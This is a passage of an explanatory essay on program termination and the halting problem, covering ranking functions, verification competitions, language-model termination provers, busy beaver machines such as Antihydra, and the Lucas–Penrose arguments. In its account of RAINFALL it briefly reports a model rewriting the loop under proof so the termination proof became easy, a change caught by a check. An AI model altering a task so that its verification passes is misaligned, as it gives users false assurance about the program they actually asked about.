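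Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, use this loop as an example, where x and y can start as any whole numbers:

```
while x > 0:
    x = x - y
    y = y + 1
```

If y starts below zero, x grows at first, so x is not a ranking function. No other linear expression ax + by + c is one either. One pass lowers its value by ay − b. If a is not zero, this amount is negative for some values of y, so the expression rises. If a is zero, the expression falls only if b is negative, and then by + c drops below zero once y is large enough, even if x is still positive and the loop is still running.

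A quadratic expression works. Medley and Manolios (2026), in *Feedback & Synthesis in LLM-Assisted Termination Proofs*, give one for essentially the same loop with the sign of y reversed. Adapted to the version above, it is (y − 1)² + 2x. The table follows a run from x = 3 and y = −2:

| Passes completed | x | y | (y − 1)² + 2x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −2 | 15 |
| 1 | 5 | −1 | 14 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 13 |
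| 3 | 6 | 1 | 12 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| 6 | 0 | 4 | 9 |

The value in the last column falls by exactly 1 with each pass, and a line of algebra proves that it always does. Before a pass the expression equals y² − 2y + 1 + 2x, and after the pass it equals y² + 2(x − y), which is 1 less. The expression is positive whenever x is, so the loop stops from every starting point.

Li and colleagues use two simpler expressions in sequence. First −y falls until y is positive, and from then on x falls. Tools often use arguments in several parts because each part can be linear, and good algorithms exist for finding linear expressions.

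Every terminating loop that uses no randomness or user input has a ranking function, namely the number of iterations remaining. A termination argument therefore exists for every such loop, but undecidability means that no algorithm finds one in every case. Checking a proposed argument is usually much easier than finding one, although checking is also undecidable in general.

### How Terminator builds an argument

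Some loops depend on choices made while they run:

```
while x > 0 and y > 0:
    if the user types "a":
        x = x - 1
        y = any number the user likes
    otherwise:
        y = y - 1
```

This loop always stops, but no whole-number ranking function proves it. If x is 2, the user can type "a" and then set y to a billion, or to any larger number, so no number fixed in advance limits how many passes remain. Terminator, a tool from Microsoft Research in the mid-2000s, gets around this by collecting several ranking functions and proving that, between any two moments in a run, at least one of them has fallen. On this loop the method can go as follows:

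1. The tool starts with the guess that x always falls.
2. A checker looks for a stretch of the run in which x does not fall. It finds a pass on which the user does not type "a".
3. The tool examines whether that stretch could repeat forever. If it could, the program would not terminate. Here it cannot, because y falls each time and has to stay above zero.
4. The tool adds y to its collection, and the checker looks for a stretch in which neither x nor y falls. There is none, so the proof is complete.

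On other programs the tool may keep adding functions without ever finishing, and it then outputs "unknown" when its time runs out.

The checker has to compare program states any number of passes apart. If we change the last branch so that the user can also reset x, each pass still lowers x or y. But the loop can now run forever, because from x = 4 and y = 5 the user can lower y and set x to 5, then lower x and set y to 5, which restores the starting values.

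Comparing all pairs of moments is enough because of a theorem about infinite sets that Frank Ramsey proved around 1930. If a run never ended, each pair of moments in it could be labelled with a function that had fallen between them. Because there are only finitely many labels, Ramsey's theorem guarantees an infinite series of moments in which every pair has the same label. That function would then have to fall forever while staying above zero, which is impossible.

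By 2011, tools of this kind could determine whether Windows device drivers, the programs that connect the operating system to hardware, terminate. The tools could handle at most about 30,000 lines of simple code, and they were weak on programs that multiply variables or have several parts running at once.

### Scores in the software verification competition

The main public test is SV-COMP, an annual competition for software verification tools. The 2025 edition compared 62 tools on 33,353 tasks with C programs, covering termination and five other properties (Beyer and Strejček, 2025, *Improvements in Software Verification and Witness Validation*). A tool earns 2 points for correctly reporting that a program terminates and 1 for correctly reporting that it may not. It loses 32 points for wrongly reporting termination and 16 for wrongly reporting an endless run. "Unknown" scores zero. Because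 a wrong answer loses 16 times as many points as the same answer earns when right, a tool gains on average from answering only if its answer is more than about 94% likely to be right.

SV-COMP's *15th Competition on Software Verification* (2026) lists 2,146 termination tasks, in which 1,346 programs terminate and 800 do not. A tool that always answered "terminates" would have scored about −23,000 points. The winner, PROTON, scored 3,368 of a possible 3,734. UAutomizer came second with 2,616 and AProVE third with 2,077. One older tool, Graves-CPA, scored −994, worse than if it had always answered "unknown", so not every tool in the competition is a partial decider in the strict sense. Even PROTON has relied on checks that give high confidence of termination, but not a proof, when it finds no endless run.

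Researchers have also tested language models on all 2,328 termination programs from the 2025 competition, using its scoring rules. They first scored single answers, then combined ten answers per program and recorded "unknown" when the answers disagreed too much.

| Model | Single answer | Ten answers combined |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 |
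| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 |

The maximum score was 4,079. Among the specialised tools, PROTON had scored 3,685, UAutomizer 3,334 and AProVE 2,219, so only PROTON was ahead of GPT-5 and Claude with ten answers. GPT-4o lost thousands of points through frequent errors when its answers counted singly, but most of that loss disappeared when disagreement among them counted as "unknown".

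The models were much worse at justifying their answers. To earn the point for a program that runs forever, a system must supply a witness, here a graph of the path the program follows forever, and a separate program must confirm it. GPT-5 supplied a valid witness for only about 41% of the programs it correctly reported as non-terminating. Part of the difficulty was the graph format. For example, one test program was a loop that runs while i is negative and adds 1 to i unless i is −5, so it runs forever exactly when i starts at −5 or below. CWM, Meta's model for reasoning about code, gave that condition correctly but drew the graph wrongly. On 40 short programs, Claude found the exact condition for non-termination 87% of the time on its first attempt, and a valid graph 80% of the time.

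Scores also fell as programs got longer. The non-terminating programs that GPT-5 correctly identified, with a valid witness, averaged about 4,900 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), while those it mistook for terminating programs averaged about 13,500. Its errors were concentrated in programs with several threads running at once, and it almost never failed on simple loops.

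Medley and Manolios criticise this experiment because it did not require proofs that programs terminate, and because models may have seen the public test programs in training. Prior exposure may be a smaller problem than it seems, since renaming the variables and functions made no difference, though a model could still recognise a familiar loop under new names. The lack of proofs matters more here, because GPT-5's answer of "terminates" is a well-informed estimate, and a program that relies on it can fail when the answer is wrong. *Transformers for Program Termination* (Alon and David, 2026) reports that groups of small neural networks trained only for this task did better than general language models, but their verdicts are also estimates.

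### Guesses that a program can check

A language model can be part of a partial decider if it supplies the termination argument and a sound program checks it. A bad guess then wastes time but cannot produce a wrong "yes". *Leveraging LLMs for Program Verification* (2024) tried this with LOOPY, a system in which a language model proposes ranking functions and an ordinary verifier accepts or rejects them. Unlike LOOPY, newer systems pass the reasons for a failure back to the model.

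*LLM-Guided Loop Bound Generation for Program Termination Verification*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes LIFT, a tool that uses a simpler kind of guess. A language model proposes an upper limit on the number of passes, and a formal checker tries to prove that the loop never exceeds it. For the loop in the table, a limit of x passes would fail, because the run from x = 3 takes six. A limit equal to the starting value of (y − 1)² + 2x would succeed. When a limit fails or is too hard to check, LIFT analyses the failure and gives the model specific feedback for another attempt. LIFT proved termination for 152 of 171 public test programs, more than any other tool in the comparison.

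RAINFALL, the system that Li and colleagues built, inserts a model's ranking function into the program as extra lines of code, together with assertions that the function decreases and stays non-negative. The result must pass three checks. The first compares the code with the original to catch changes to the program itself. In one attempt at the loop in the table, the model changed "x = x − y" to "x = x − 1", which made the proof easy but the program different. The second check confirms that no required assertion is missing, and the third tries to prove the assertions. When the model proposed −y followed by x − 2, the verifier found a counterexample at x = 1 and y = 1, where both expressions are already negative but the loop still runs. Given this counterexample in its prompt, the model replaced x − 2 with x, and the verifier proved the assertions.

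With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as its model, RAINFALL proved termination for 333 of 358 C programs (93%), compared with 311 for PROTON 2.1, the winner of the 2026 competition. With the newer GPT-5.5, it solved more programs in less time. Combining RAINFALL with PROTON left only 12 programs unsolved, a 97% success rate on a problem that no algorithm can solve completely. However, all the programs have a single loop, and the proofs ignore overflow, which happens when a number becomes too large for the memory reserved for it.

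Medley and Manolios divide the work differently between the prover and the language model. They use ACL2s, a version of the theorem prover ACL2 that accepts a function only after a proof that it terminates. In one of their examples, a function triples x and doubles y as long as x is positive and less than y, and adds 1 to y as long as y is less than x. ACL2s determines that the second loop can never lead back to the first, because adding 1 to y cannot make it exceed x, so each loop can be proved to terminate separately. The built-in analysis fails on the first loop, so the language model has to find a ranking function for that loop only.

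This division helped because the models were poor at breaking up problems. They often failed on a trivial combination of two functions they could handle separately. The joint system solved 39% more problems than the best model alone and more than three times as many as the prover's built-in analysis. Many of the problems were newly generated, which makes memorisation less likely. One of the models, gpt-oss-120b, sometimes got stuck in a loop. While looking for a ranking function, it tried adding the constant 3,121, then 3,122, then 3,123, and continued until it ran out of room for text.

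Both designs keep the guarantee of a symbolic prover and return "unknown" less often. This is good evidence against premise 4 for this task. A system for a provably undecidable problem can answer most of the questions people put to it and give no wrong answers, as long as its checker is sound.

### Almost every program, in one sense

These success rates apply to programs that somebody selected. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, prove a result about all programs, at least for one kind of Turing machine. The machine reads and writes only 0 and 1, on a tape that has a left end and extends forever to the right. If the head moves left from the first square, it falls off the tape and the computation ends, but this does not count as halting.

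A machine with n states has 2n instructions, one for each combination of a state and a symbol. Each instruction specifies a symbol to write, a direction to move and a next state, which may be "halt". This gives 4(n + 1) options per instruction and (4(n + 1))²ⁿ machines in all. The theorem describes an algorithm that decides whether a machine halts on a blank tape for a share of these machines that approaches 100% as n grows.

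The algorithm runs the machine until it halts, falls off the tape or returns to an earlier state, which takes at most n steps. In the first two cases the answer is known, and in the third the algorithm gives up. It rarely gives up on a machine with an enormous number of states, because nearly every early step takes the machine to a state it has not visited before. Across all machines, the instruction in a new state is as likely to move the head left as right, so the head's movement behaves like a random walk. George Pólya's 1921 work on random walks implies that such a walk eventually falls off the left end of the tape with probability 1.

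Half of all machines fall off the tape by moving left on their first step. Among very large machines, about 62.5% have fallen off by the third step and about 99% after 6,400 steps, so the theorem's "almost all" needs machines with far more than 6,400 states. *Universality and Almost Decidability* uses the term "almost decidable" for any set that an algorithm can decide on a decidable collection of cases whose share of the whole approaches 100%.

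*Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) calls the set of unsettled cases "negligible", but that set could include every program anyone wants to run.

The algorithm succeeds because almost all machines crash before doing anything interesting. Hamkins and Miasnikov compare these machines to C++ programs. If texts with syntax errors count as programs that do nothing, then almost every C++ program does nothing, and an algorithm that only looks for syntax errors is almost always right. Their proof fails for the equally common machines whose tape is endless in both directions, since the head cannot fall off. They left open whether the same result holds for those machines, and could settle only the easy 13.5% of cases in which no instruction leads to "halt".

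The theorem is therefore no evidence that termination tools will work on useful software, but it does show that a problem can be undecidable even if the share of hard cases approaches zero.

### Does automatic programming require a halting decider?

In *When Colorless Green DNNs Sleep Furiously in an Unexplainable Fantasy* (Communications of the ACM), Walid Saba uses the halting problem to argue that AI will never replace programmers. Suppose an AI writes a program A. To check that A works, the AI has to run it inside a test program, which might never stop. If the test doesn't stop, the AI cannot tell whether A or the test is at fault. A second program that tests the first test might not stop either, and so on without end. Saba concludes that "we can never automate the construction (nor the testing) of computer programs".

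The halting theorem rules out a decider that works for every program, but an AI that writes programs can choose which ones to write. It can write a program together with a ranking function and have a checker confirm that the function proves termination. If the checker outputs "unknown", the AI can discard the program and write another. ACL2, Lean and Rocq already require a termination proof for every function admitted to their logic, and people write substantial software in them. The same checker can be used on every program and can have a time limit, so the AI doesn't need another program to test whether the checker halts.

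For any sound checker of this kind, some programs always stop but have no proof that the checker would accept, so the AI would never deliver them. As a result, it may be unable to meet some specifications. No algorithm can produce a correct program for every specification that has one. If Saba had claimed only that automatic programming cannot always succeed, the claim would be right. But human programmers also run tests that might never stop, and they interrupt the ones that take too long, so if automatic programming were impossible for this reason, ordinary programming would be impossible too.

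Saba aims the article at neural networks and ends by calling for symbolic knowledge and reasoning. The halting argument does not support that preference, because it would apply equally to a symbolic program that writes programs.

### What benchmark selection hides

All 2,146 termination tasks at SV-COMP 2026 have known answers, because the organisers could not score them otherwise. This excludes any program whose termination nobody has been able to settle, even a very short one, and some very short programs are extremely hard. The success rates therefore cover only questions that somebody had already answered. RAINFALL's test set is narrower still, because it contains only programs that terminate, so the correct answer is never "no".

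The programs are also smaller and more alike than software in general. Those from 2025 averaged about 6,000 tokens, and roughly a quarter came from one group, "product lines", made up of variants of the same software. GPT-5 failed on only 1.3% of that group. Li and colleagues removed 93 duplicates from one of their two test collections, which left 188 programs. Some programs appear in both collections and count twice towards the total of 358.

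Rankings can change greatly with the type of program. The competition puts termination tasks from Linux device drivers in a separate category, so they do not affect the main termination score. On those 215 tasks, PROTON scored 37 out of a possible 257 points and UAutomizer scored 201. Choosing a tool for driver code from the main ranking would have meant choosing the wrong one.

The selection of test programs may also make termination look harder to decide than it is. Contributors have a reason to submit programs that gave their tools trouble, while much everyday code consists of loops that go through a list once and stop. Measuring this bias would require a random sample of loops from working software, including those that no person or tool can settle.

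## Where halting questions become hard: the busy beaver

Nobody has a random sample of working software that includes the programs no tool can settle, but researchers can examine every program of a given size if that size is very small. The mathematician Tibor Radó gave them a reason to do so in 1962, when he introduced the busy beaver problem.

It concerns Turing machines that read and write only 0 and 1 and start on a blank tape, with a 0 in every square. The tape is endless in both directions. The busy beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any such machine with n states takes before halting. Machines that run forever do not count. The table follows the winner among two-state machines, whose states are A and B:

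| Step | State | Reads | Writes | Moves | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 1 | right | B |
| 2 | B | 0 | 1 | left | A |
| 3 | A | 1 | 1 | left | B |
| 4 | B | 0 | 1 | left | A |
| 5 | A | 0 | 1 | right | B |
| 6 | B | 1 | 1 | right | halt |

Every other two-state machine either halts within six steps or runs forever, so BB(2) = 6. The other values up to four states are BB(1) = 1, BB(3) = 21 and BB(4) = 107.

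Suppose a program could compute BB(n) for every n. To decide whether an n-state machine halts on a blank tape, we could compute BB(n) and run the machine for that many steps. If it was still running, it would never halt, because no n-state machine that halts runs longer. This would also solve the general halting problem, since for any program p and input x we can build a machine that writes x on the blank tape and then runs p. So no program can compute BB(n) for every n. An upper bound would work as well as the exact value, so no computable function stays above BB(n) for every n either. Each value is still a whole number that some program prints, and the difficulty is proving which number it is.

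### All the five-state machines

A five-state machine has ten instructions. If halting counts as a single option, each instruction has 21 options, which makes 21¹⁰ machines, nearly 17 trillion. Most differ only in the names of their states or in instructions they never reach. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, avoid these duplicates by starting with an empty table of instructions and running the machine. Whenever it needs a missing instruction, they make a separate machine for each meaningfully different option. This leaves 181,385,789 machines.

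A series of partial deciders then worked through the list, each passing on the machines it could not settle. The machines that halt were easy to settle, since none takes more than about 47 million steps, although nobody could be certain of that beforehand. To prove that a machine runs forever, most of the deciders looked for a description that fits the starting position, still fits after any further step, and never fits a position in which the machine halts. For example, suppose that whenever a machine is in state A and reads 0, it writes 1, moves right and stays in state A. A suitable description is "the machine is in state A, and the tape is blank from the head rightwards". This description fits after every step, so the machine cannot halt, even though it never returns to an earlier position.

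None of the deciders could settle thirteen machines, about one in 14 million, so these needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, behaves chaotically for more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into an endless loop. The proof for another, Skelet #17, is almost 7,000 lines long. All thirteen run forever, so BB(5) is 47,176,870, the running time of a machine that Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found in 1989. Allen Brady, who had published the proof for BB(4), predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove this.

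Brady settled the last few machines in the earlier proof by studying long printouts and judging "to the author's satisfaction" that they would run forever. The proof for five states does not rely on such judgement, because it is written in Rocq, a proof assistant (software that mechanically checks every step of a formal proof). An anonymous contributor called mxdys released it in the spring of 2024. According to BusyBeaverWiki's monthly newsletter *TMBR* (2026), Marcelo Fornet used Anthropic's model Claude to translate the proof into Lean, another proof assistant, in July 2026. On 14 July the translation lacked only Skelet #1 and Skelet #17, and it was complete on 25 July.

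### Antihydra

The same approach has not been enough for six states. One reason is that a six-state machine that has run for trillions of steps may still halt, so running it and waiting gives very little information. In June 2025, mxdys found a six-state machine that halts after more steps than a tower of ten million tens (10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10, and so on). Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* reports that mxdys broke this record about a week later.

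The other reason is a six-state machine called Antihydra, which mxdys noticed in June 2024. A contributor called Racheline soon worked out that it does the same as this program, which BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* gives in Python:

```
h = 8
c = 0
while c is not -1:
    if h is even:  c = c + 2
    if h is odd:   c = c - 1
    h = h + half of h, rounded down
```

The first eight passes go as follows:

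| Passes completed | h | c |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 12 | 2 |
| 2 | 18 | 4 |
| 3 | 27 | 6 |
| 4 | 40 | 5 |
| 5 | 60 | 7 |
| 6 | 90 | 9 |
| 7 | 135 | 11 |
| 8 | 202 | 10 |

Antihydra halts if the number of odd values of h ever exceeds twice the number of even ones. Proving that it runs forever would require showing that this never happens, and no known technique controls the pattern of odd and even values well enough. The difficulty resembles that of the Collatz conjecture, which is that repeatedly halving a positive whole number when it is even, and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, always leads to 1 eventually. Mathematicians have failed to prove this for decades. John Conway proved in 1972 that for a broader class of such rules, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a starting number ever reaches 1. His theorem concerns the whole class and does not show that the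 question about Antihydra is unanswerable.

There is nevertheless a strong reason to expect that Antihydra never halts. If each value were independently even or odd with equal probability, c would follow a random walk, rising by 2 or falling by 1 with equal probability and gaining half a point per pass on average. Let p be the probability that this walk ever falls to one point below its start. It does so immediately with probability ½. Otherwise it has gone up by 2 and must come down by 3, one point at a time, which has probability p³. So p = ½ + ½p³, which gives p = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. To halt from a given value of c, Antihydra has to come down by c + 1 points, which has probability p to the power of c + 1. After three passes c is 6, and the probability is already about 3%. Researchers have followed the program for 2³⁸ passes, about 275 billion, by which time c exceeds 137 billion.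 The probability that it will ever halt is then less than 1 in 10 to the power of 28 billion.

This is not a proof, because h follows a fixed rule and nobody has shown that the rule behaves enough like a coin toss. Busy beaver researchers call such machines "probviously" non-halting. Other six-state machines probviously halt, but only after runs too long for anyone to simulate. BusyBeaverWiki's *Cryptids* reports that the same kind of estimate gives another machine a 60% chance of entering an endless repeating pattern and a 40% chance of halting. Those odds are too close to support a confident guess.

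### The shrinking list of undecided machines

Researchers publish lists of the six-state machines that nobody has yet proved to halt or to run forever. The counts in the table treat machines as one if a proof shows that their halting questions are equivalent:

| Date | Undecided six-state machines |
|---|---|
| End of January 2026 | 1,314 |
| End of February | 1,214 |
| Start of July | 1,094 |
| End of July | 1,064 |
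| 31 August | 999 |
| 30 September | 797 |
| 30 October | 608 |

The figure for 30 October comes from BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, which also gives a count of 1,303 when equivalent machines are not merged. The list lost 391 entries in September and October, more than in the previous seven months combined. BusyBeaverWiki attributes the acceleration in September largely to AI solvers. In August, a language model had already helped mxdys produce proofs for 20 machines, write 32 further proofs in Rocq, and find settings for existing deciders that settled another ten machines.

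AI systems have also clarified why some machines remain undecided. *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Google DeepMind that simulates a machine and compresses its tape into blocks of repeated symbols. The language model Gemini then guesses rules for how the lengths of the blocks change, tests them on further simulations and drafts a proof, which an AI agent translates into Lean. For eleven machines that nobody had analysed in detail, the system found and proved exact rules similar to Antihydra's. Each machine halts if and only if its rules lead to a certain configuration, which reduces its halting problem to a question about arithmetic. None of these questions has been answered, so all eleven machines remain undecided.

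More than half the machines came off the list in nine months, so most of them had needed better methods or more effort. Researchers already regarded at least 18 of the remaining machines in August as tied to hard mathematical problems. BB(6) will remain unknown until somebody settles all the remaining machines, including Antihydra.

### Halting questions that encode mathematics

People came across Antihydra by searching through all the small machines. They have built other machines on purpose, so that halting depends on a famous mathematical question. The search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem is one such program, and others follow the same plan. The machine in *Hardness of busy beaver value BB(15)* (2021) writes one power of 2 after another in base 3, where the only digits are 0, 1 and 2, and looks for a 2 among the digits. The number 2⁸, or 256, is 100111 in base 3 and contains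 none. Paul Erdős conjectured that every larger power of 2 contains at least one. The machine skips the known exceptions and halts if it finds another. The table shows the smallest machines of this type as of late October 2026:

| The machine halts exactly if | States |
|---|---|
| a power of 2 larger than 2⁸ has no digit 2 in base 3 | 14 |
| an even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes (Goldbach's conjecture is false) | 21 |
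| Fermat's Last Theorem is false | 90 |
| the Riemann hypothesis is false | 95 |
| the standard axioms of set theory contradict each other | 215 |

The Riemann hypothesis is less obviously a question about halting. Bernhard Riemann's conjecture of 1859 concerns the zeros of a function of complex numbers, and it tightly limits how far the count of primes can stray from a standard estimate. A program cannot check infinitely many zeros, each with infinitely many decimals. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, used an equivalent statement about whole numbers instead. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly if, for every n from 1 upwards, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/δ(n) differs from n²/2 by an amount whose square is less than 36n³, where δ(n) is a certain product of primes that depends on n. A program can check each n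 exactly in a finite time, so it can go through them in order and halt at the first failure.

The first machine to do this had 5,372 states, and a version from the same year had 744. Joseph Shunia published one with 120 in September 2026, and Google DeepMind reduced the number to 95 in October. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found together with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians used several proof-checkers the next day to confirm that every step is valid. All of these machines therefore run forever.

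A termination tool would have returned "unknown" for the 120-state machine, however long it searched with its usual methods. The proof came from ideas about the mathematics the machine encodes. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and Claude contributed a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof settles infinitely many halting questions, since anyone can write endless variants of the program, but it does not settle Antihydra.

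### Machines that set theory cannot settle

Nearly all of mathematics can be derived from the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms of set theory (ZF). The last machine in the table lists everything provable from these axioms and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine never halts. But ZF cannot prove this, because doing so would prove ZF's own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for any consistent theory of this kind. Adding the axiom of choice makes no difference.

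The hard part is fitting such a search into few states. Yedidia and Aaronson built the first explicit machine whose halting ZF cannot settle. It has 7,910 states and uses a statement by Harvey Friedman, who never published his proof of its independence. Others later built machines that search for contradictions directly, and had reached 432 states by August 2025. In October 2026 several people, most of them working with ChatGPT or Claude, reduced the number to 335, 254, 230 and finally 215. Vladimir Reshetnikov found the 215-state machine and used Claude to formalise the result in Rocq, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*. Elliot Glazer has also checked the result by computer within Peano arithmetic, a much weaker theory than ZF.

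It follows that ZF cannot prove the value of BB(215). If it could, it could also prove that the machine runs for more than this number of steps and so never halts. The same applies to every larger number of states. The proof of BB(5) needs only ZF, so the first value that ZF cannot prove lies somewhere from BB(6) to BB(215). Aaronson, in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, wondered after the records of 2025 whether it might come as early as BB(7), BB(8) or BB(9). Nobody has shown, for any particular six-state machine, that ZF cannot decide whether it halts.

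### How close the hard cases are to everyday reasoning

Even very short programs can pose hard halting questions. Antihydra has six states, and the equivalent program has six lines and uses nothing more advanced than halving. Contributors to the Busy Beaver Challenge have found Collatz-like behaviour among the smallest unsettled programs in several other programming languages, so the difficulty is not specific to Turing machines. A designer therefore cannot ensure that a reasoner avoids hard cases by giving it only short programs or small knowledge bases.

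It can be hard to tell whether a short program halts, because its length limits neither how long it runs nor how large its numbers become. Most everyday loops have an obvious ranking function, such as the number of items left in a list. A proof that Antihydra never halts would need a pattern that holds on every pass. But c rises or falls depending on h, which keeps growing and never repeats a value, so there is no obvious pattern.

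The known hard cases are far from the subjects of everyday reasoning. People found them by searching millions of meaningless machines, or built them to encode a problem that was already famous. Scheduling a meeting or diagnosing an infection does not normally depend on whether odd numbers will ever outnumber even ones by two to one in an endless sequence. This is weaker evidence than a survey of everyday questions would be, and a useful program could contain a loop like Antihydra's by accident. Still, the known cases give little support to premise 4, which requires such cases to matter for general intelligence.

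Even a system that encountered Antihydra would rarely need a proof of whether it halts. If the system had to decide whether to wait for the program to finish, it could use the random walk estimate, which would be more reliable than almost anything else it believed, including that its own hardware was working. To remain sound, it would have to record this belief as an estimate rather than a theorem. Mathematics is the main field that requires a proof, and mathematicians have always had to work on questions without knowing whether one exists.

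## Whether people and neural networks escape the limit

Premise 5 of the argument is that people, or neural networks, escape the limit that undecidability places on symbolic systems. If this is false, the theorem of Church and Turing applies to every candidate for general intelligence and gives no reason to prefer one to another. The best-known argument that people escape the limit uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The argument that neural networks escape it is usually less explicit, and starts from the observation that a language model will answer questions on which a theorem prover outputs "unknown".

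### Lucas's argument

The philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued that no machine can do everything a human mind can do:

- A machine that produces truths of arithmetic follows definite rules from definite starting assumptions. It therefore corresponds to a formal theory, and it can produce only the theorems of that theory.
- If the theory is consistent, Gödel's theorem supplies a sentence that it cannot prove.
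- A person who studies the machine can construct this sentence and see that it is true.
- The person can therefore do something that the machine cannot. The same goes for every other machine, so none is an adequate model of the mind.

The contrary program's sentence from the incompleteness proof, "This program never halts on its own text", is an example of a sentence the machine cannot prove. Adding it to the machine's axioms produces a different machine with a new unprovable sentence. Lucas also considered a machine that adds such sentences automatically, without end. The rule for adding them is then part of the machine, so Gödel's method produces another unprovable sentence. In a retrospect on *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) admitted that Turing's theorem is easier to prove than Gödel's and applies more directly to machines. He had chosen Gödel's because it raises questions about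 truth.

Turing considered such an argument in 1950. He thought the limitation mattered little, because people make mistakes too, and because a person who outdoes one machine has not outdone all machines at once. Lucas replied that he did not need to outdo them all at once. He argued that anyone who believes the mind is a machine must say which machine, and that a single truth the mind can see but that machine cannot prove refutes the claim. This is a fair answer to Turing only if the person can see that the sentence the machine cannot prove is true.

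Gödel's theorem shows only that if the theory is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, points out that the machine can also prove this conditional statement. If the machine is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. The person therefore outdoes the machine only by knowing that the machine's theory is consistent.

It may be easy to know that a small theory is consistent, but it is much harder for a theory as rich as everything a mathematician uses. In the late nineteenth century, logicians took for granted that every condition defines a set, until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from this assumption in 1901. Lucas mentions this case and concedes that simple arithmetic could conceivably turn out to be inconsistent too. He answers that people would then repair the theory because they are determined not to tolerate contradictions.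 But his argument requires knowing that no contradictions remain, and a determination to remove them when they appear does not provide that knowledge.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. In ordinary logic a contradiction implies every sentence, so an inconsistent theory has no unprovable sentences and Lucas's argument does not apply to it. Lucas answered that people contradict themselves by mistake, and that someone who reasoned from an inconsistent theory would be prepared to assert anything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* describes two replies. The machine might use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply everything, or the contradiction might be so well hidden that nobody has ever reasoned from it.

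Lucas also held that a mind may assert its own consistency on informal grounds, since Gödel ruled out only a formal proof from inside the theory. A program can do this too, by storing "my axioms are consistent" as a well-supported belief, separate from its theorems. Lucas would then apply Gödel's method to the whole program, including its beliefs. But the person applying it would have to know that those beliefs are consistent as well, which is harder because some of them are guesses.

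*Provability of Consistency* (2026) disputes the claim that a machine cannot verify its own consistency. It treats consistency, as Hilbert did, as a claim about actual derivations, and it argues that the standard axioms of arithmetic can be used to verify their own consistency in this sense. They still cannot prove the single sentence that Gödel used to express consistency. A defender of Lucas can therefore maintain that machines have this limit, but has to argue that consistency really requires Gödel's sentence.

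Even a person who knew that a theory was consistent might be unable to construct its Gödel sentence. In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out that constructing it takes a thorough understanding of the theory, and that a theory matching a human mind could be too complicated for anyone to understand. Lucas's argument would then establish only that either no formal theory captures human arithmetic, or any theory that does is beyond human comprehension. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help. But a machine that received outside information could also learn things it could not prove alone. Chalmers makes this point about people who discover their own program through brain research, which would give them information from outside the system.

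People also have blind spots of the kind that Lucas found in machines. C. H. Whiteley gave an example in 1962, the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. If he does not, it is true, and everyone except Lucas can say so, but that is no reason to think they are more intelligent than he is.

### Penrose's two arguments

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Summarising the earlier book, Penrose (1990) suggested that physical law may allow processes that no computer can properly simulate, probably in an area where present physics has an important gap. In the later book he proposed that consciousness depends on quantum effects in microtubules, tiny structures inside cells. Most of the support for these physical proposals comes from the argument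 about Gödel, so critics have concentrated on that argument.

*Shadows of the Mind* contains two versions of Penrose's argument. In one, he argues that human mathematical reasoning cannot be a formal system that people could know to be sound. Chalmers accepts this. If we are a sound system F, we cannot establish that F is sound, which is unsurprising if F is as complicated as a brain. Penrose tries to rule out our being such a system by arguing that F must consist of axioms and rules of inference. He argues that we could tell that F is sound, because we would recognise each axiom as true and could hardly be relying on rules that we find dubious.

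Chalmers objects that F might be a simulation of a whole brain, which takes a statement as input, runs for a while and outputs "yes" or "no". Such a program has no recognisable axioms. A theorem by the logician William Craig lets us rewrite the program as axioms and rules, but these may be about as complicated as the program itself, and we could not tell that they are valid by inspecting them. The objection applies fully to neural networks. Chalmers thinks that even a defender of logic-based AI might have a reply, since someone could reliably use a complex rule without being able to verify it.

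The other version avoids the question of whether we could recognise F as sound. In his reply to critics, Penrose (1996) restates it roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that F contains every method of mathematical proof available to people, or "I am F" for short.
2. Mathematicians trust their methods of proof, so F is sound. If we add the assumption "I am F", the enlarged system F′ is sound too.
3. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true, and F′ cannot prove it.
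4. But I have just derived this sentence from the assumption that I am F, which is exactly the kind of thing that F′ should be able to do.
5. So I am not F, and the same reasoning applies to any other system.

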